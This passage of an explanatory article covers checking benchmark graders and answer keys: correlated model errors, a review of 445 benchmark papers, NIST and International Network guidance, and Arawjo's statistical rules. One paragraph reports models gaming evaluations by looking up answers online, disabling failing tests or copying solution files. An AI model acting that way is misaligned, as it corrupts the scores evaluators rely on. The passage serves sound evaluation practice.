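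Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of an error in the answer key than it seems, because models' errors are not independent. Zhou and colleagues calculate that four models, each right 65% of the time, would all be wrong and agree on at most 0.35⁴, or 1.5%, of questions, but this assumes independent errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the answers were shuffled between questions. On 134 of the 1,500 questions, all the usable answers agreed with each other and contradicted the key, and the paper rightly calls these only candidate errors.

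Checking model confidence doesn't solve the problem either. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) searched for faults using the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Experts had identified nine flawed questions among 373 from MMLU, and the paper's signals found between two and four of them.

AI auditors seem to do better than people on some tasks but not others. On FrontierMath, an AI-assisted review exposed far more errors than the earlier human checks, probably because finding a mistake there means solving a very hard problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers found more faults than the agents, especially tests that checked too little, which a reviewer can notice only by imagining a wrong solution that would pass.

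Even a careful AI review can't show that the items it didn't flag are sound. The medical study included a random sample of 60 questions on which all twelve models had agreed with the answer key, and the auditor rejected none of those keys. By the rule of three, that would limit the error rate in this group to 5%. But the auditor was also a language model, and it may share any mistaken belief that led the other twelve to agree with a wrong key. The researchers are releasing the flagged questions for doctors to review. Doctors should also check some of the 60 unflagged questions.

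## What official guidance and surveys of practice say about checking graders

Other benchmark papers often lack confidence intervals too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then read the titles and abstracts and kept 522 papers that seemed to present a new benchmark. A team of 29 experts divided these among themselves, rejected 77, and answered a fixed set of questions about each of the other 445. The benchmarks scored responses in these ways:

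| Scoring method | Used at least in part | Used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Soft match, with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| LLM judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

LLM judges are probably more common now, since the newest of these papers date from 2024. The percentages are also rough, because when two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, their lists of scoring methods overlapped by only 55% on average. Bean and colleagues don't report how well the experts agreed on the question about statistics.

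None of the review's questions covered whether a benchmark's authors had compared the automated grader with people, so the review can't be used to estimate how common manual audits are. A paper that reported careful error bars for scores from an unchecked grader would count among the 16%.

The review relied on an automated grader too, because GPT-4o mini decided which papers the experts would read. The researchers checked its decisions on 50 papers drawn at random from the 2,189:

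| | Human: relevant | Human: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Model rejects | 1 | 39 | 40 |

The error rate is 3 in 50, or 6%, with a Wilson interval of 2.1% to 16.2%. Wrongly keeping a paper mattered much less than wrongly rejecting one, because experts read every paper the model kept and could remove any that didn't belong, but nobody read the 1,667 it rejected. One mistake in the 40 rejections checked suggests that the review lost about 42 relevant papers, with an interval of roughly 7 to 215. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have missed papers but don't estimate how many. Checking 200 rejections and finding 5 mistakes would have given the same estimate with an interval of about 18 to 95.

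The paper ends with a checklist for people who build benchmarks. Several items bear on grading:

- Check any software that extracts answers from responses for accuracy, consistency and bias.
- Verify the quality of all the questions.
- Report the sample size, justify it, and give the uncertainty of every main score.
- Look for scoring biases when analysing the models' errors.

The checklist includes no explicit instruction to compare an LLM judge's verdicts with people's. Authors may also skip an item if they explain why, and the checklist gives the cost of computing confidence intervals as a possible reason. That may be fair when an interval requires running an expensive model many times, but it doesn't apply to a grader audit, where the interval takes a few seconds to calculate from counts the auditor already has.

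A checklist reveals grader errors only if someone reads graded responses. Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to GSM8K and concluded that the benchmark was generally valid. They called its answer format simple and raised no concern about the string match, but Truong and colleagues found faults in it when they checked by hand.

### The NIST draft

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary. They are voluntary and cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results.

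Ian Arawjo of the Université de Montréal writes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) that proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute between them ask for confidence intervals and for "error mitigation" when an LLM judge does the grading. Arawjo adds that such calls often don't recommend methods.

The comment period closed on March 31, 2026. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments, so any proposals about graders are public only if the commenters released them. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

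### The International Network's document

*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice on graders. The Network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The document builds on the NIST draft and is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute announced it in July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

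The Network wants evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading, because automation favours what a machine can easily score over what the evaluator wants to know. If they do automate it, they should compare the grader with human judgements on a representative sample. The Network calls this comparison one of the most important procedural differences between human and automated grading. It doesn't explain how to obtain a representative sample, but a random sample would qualify, as would a stratified one with the right weights. For LLM judges, it also suggests the optional steps of using several judges or rubrics, measuring their agreement, and applying prediction-powered inference.

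The document also recommends that evaluators check the grader for bias and calibration, but it does so in one sentence and gives no procedure. For a pass-or-fail grader, the obvious check for bias is to compare false acceptances with false rejections, separately for each model. Calibration matters when the grader outputs a confidence score. If it gives each response in a group a 90% chance of being correct, people should find about 90% of the group correct.

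The document says evaluators should use the same rubric and grader for every model they compare. This is sensible but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, as Fiedler's biology example showed.

Another rule is to keep the data for adjusting an evaluation separate from the data for the final result. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for adjustments and 20–30% for the final test. Scoring is part of the evaluation, so the rule should also cover a judge's instructions. But a 20% test set can be too small for an audit, since on a benchmark of 500 questions it has only 100. The Network notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers usually matter more.

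The document deals mainly with tests of what models can do and excludes tests of their safeguards and of how they tend to behave. Some of the least accurate graders described earlier, including the MLCommons evaluator, come from the areas it leaves out.

### Debugging an evaluation

The Network treats debugging as continuing throughout an evaluation. Evaluators start with small runs, read transcripts, add automated checks and compare the results with other evidence. When they find a fault, they should record it, decide whether to rerun the affected part and note what they changed. They should also keep complete logs, including the judge's.

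The advice on reading transcripts is to look particularly at failed runs and anomalous outputs, which is a good way to find false rejections, misunderstood instructions and formatting errors but can miss undeserved passes. The same section warns that models may search for the answers online, disable failing tests or copy a solution file left in the test environment. A run that passes this way may look ordinary to someone skimming transcripts for anomalies, so evaluators also need to read some randomly chosen passes.

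For larger sets of transcripts, the document suggests programs that look for set phrases and language models that scan for cheating. It recommends checking the language-model scanners against human labels on a representative sample. If cheating is rare, it is better to read everything the scanner flags and a random sample of the rest, as in the deception example.

The Network also recommends comparing early results with published scores for the same model. A large difference can reveal that a provider is serving a degraded version. Matching scores are weaker evidence that the grading is right, because the developer may have used the same faulty grader.

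### Why there is no official error limit

Neither Bean and colleagues nor the Network set a maximum error rate for graders or a minimum number of responses to check by hand. They don't say why, but there are good reasons to avoid a universal number. An error rate that is harmless when two models are 20 points apart can reverse their order when they are 2 points apart. The number of responses to check also depends on how often the grader errs and how many responses are wrong. Researchers can also game a fixed limit, for example by adding easy responses to the sample to reach 95% agreement.

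When guidance sets no number, however, almost any check complies. Even the check of 50 responses in *PersistBench* would satisfy the Network's request for a human comparison, if those responses were representative. A researcher could also comply by looking at the agreement rate first and then deciding that it is high enough.

A reasonable compromise would be to require evaluators to choose and justify their own limit and sample size before the audit. The Network's glossary already recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments, and a draft of the report, before they start work on the model. That plan could easily include a limit for the grader.

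### Arawjo's stricter rules

Arawjo gives more specific advice than the official texts. Arawjo's main rule is never to run a statistical test directly on an LLM judge's scores, however well the judge agrees with people. Instead, researchers should have people grade part of the data and use those grades to correct every estimate, interval and test. In Arawjo's simulations, for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect, presumably because a small, consistent bias stands out more when there is little random disagreement to hide it.

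Arawjo also gives a rule of thumb based on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's grades and people's. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In Kim's planning formula, a ρ² of 0.4 means the judge can reduce the number of human grades needed by at most 40%.

The error rate equivalent to each limit depends on the share of responses that are correct and the direction of the grader's errors. If half the responses are correct and the grader errs equally in both directions, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to an error rate of 18%, and 0.2 to 28%. These limits are lenient, but the rule assumes that human grades will correct the result. The deception judge from the earlier example has a ρ² of 0.30, which is below the level Arawjo considers worthwhile, while the grader in the invented audit is well above it at 0.72.

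Arawjo prefers one confidence interval for the difference between two models over a separate interval for each, because both models answer the same questions, so some of the noise cancels out. The intervals should also be wider when there are many comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, ordinary 95% intervals would show about two false differences on average.

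| | Bean and colleagues | The Network | Arawjo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the grader | Accuracy, consistency and bias of answer extraction | Comparison with people on a representative sample; bias and calibration | Correlation with human grades |
| Minimum number of human grades | None | None | 15 |
| Minimum quality | None | None | ρ² of 0.2, preferably 0.4 |
| Human grades used to correct the results | Not mentioned | Optional | Always |
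| Uncertainty | For all main scores | For reported results | For all estimates and differences |

The minimum of 15 grades is only a cut-off in Arawjo's software. Fifteen grades are far too few to measure a grader's error rate, because even with no disagreements, the upper limit on that rate is 18%.

### A complete audit statement

This information takes little space to report. The statement below uses the four counts from the invented audit of 200 responses, and its other details, including the 10% limit, are also invented.

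> An LLM judge graded two models' answers to 1,000 questions. The auditors drew 200 questions at random from those not used to develop the judge, and took one model's answer to each, 100 per model. Two subject experts graded these answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, the models' names or each other's grades. They agreed on 191, and a third expert settled the other 9 under the same conditions. The judge returned a verdict on every answer and differed from the final human grades on 15 (7.5%, 95% Wilson interval 4.6% to 12.0%). It passed 10 of the 100 wrong answers (10%, interval 5.5% to 17.4%) and failed 5 of the 100 correct ones (5%, interval 2.2% to 11.2%). It wrongly passed 5 answers and wrongly failed 2 from model A, and wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 3 from model B. Three of the 15 disagreements came from errors in the answer key. The judge's pass rate was 2.5 percentage points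 too high (interval −1.3 to 6.3). The auditors had decided in advance to correct the scores if the upper limit of the interval for the error rate exceeded 10%. It was 12.0%, so the paper reports both models' scores after correction by prediction-powered inference. The judge's version and instructions, the sampling code and all 200 grades are public.
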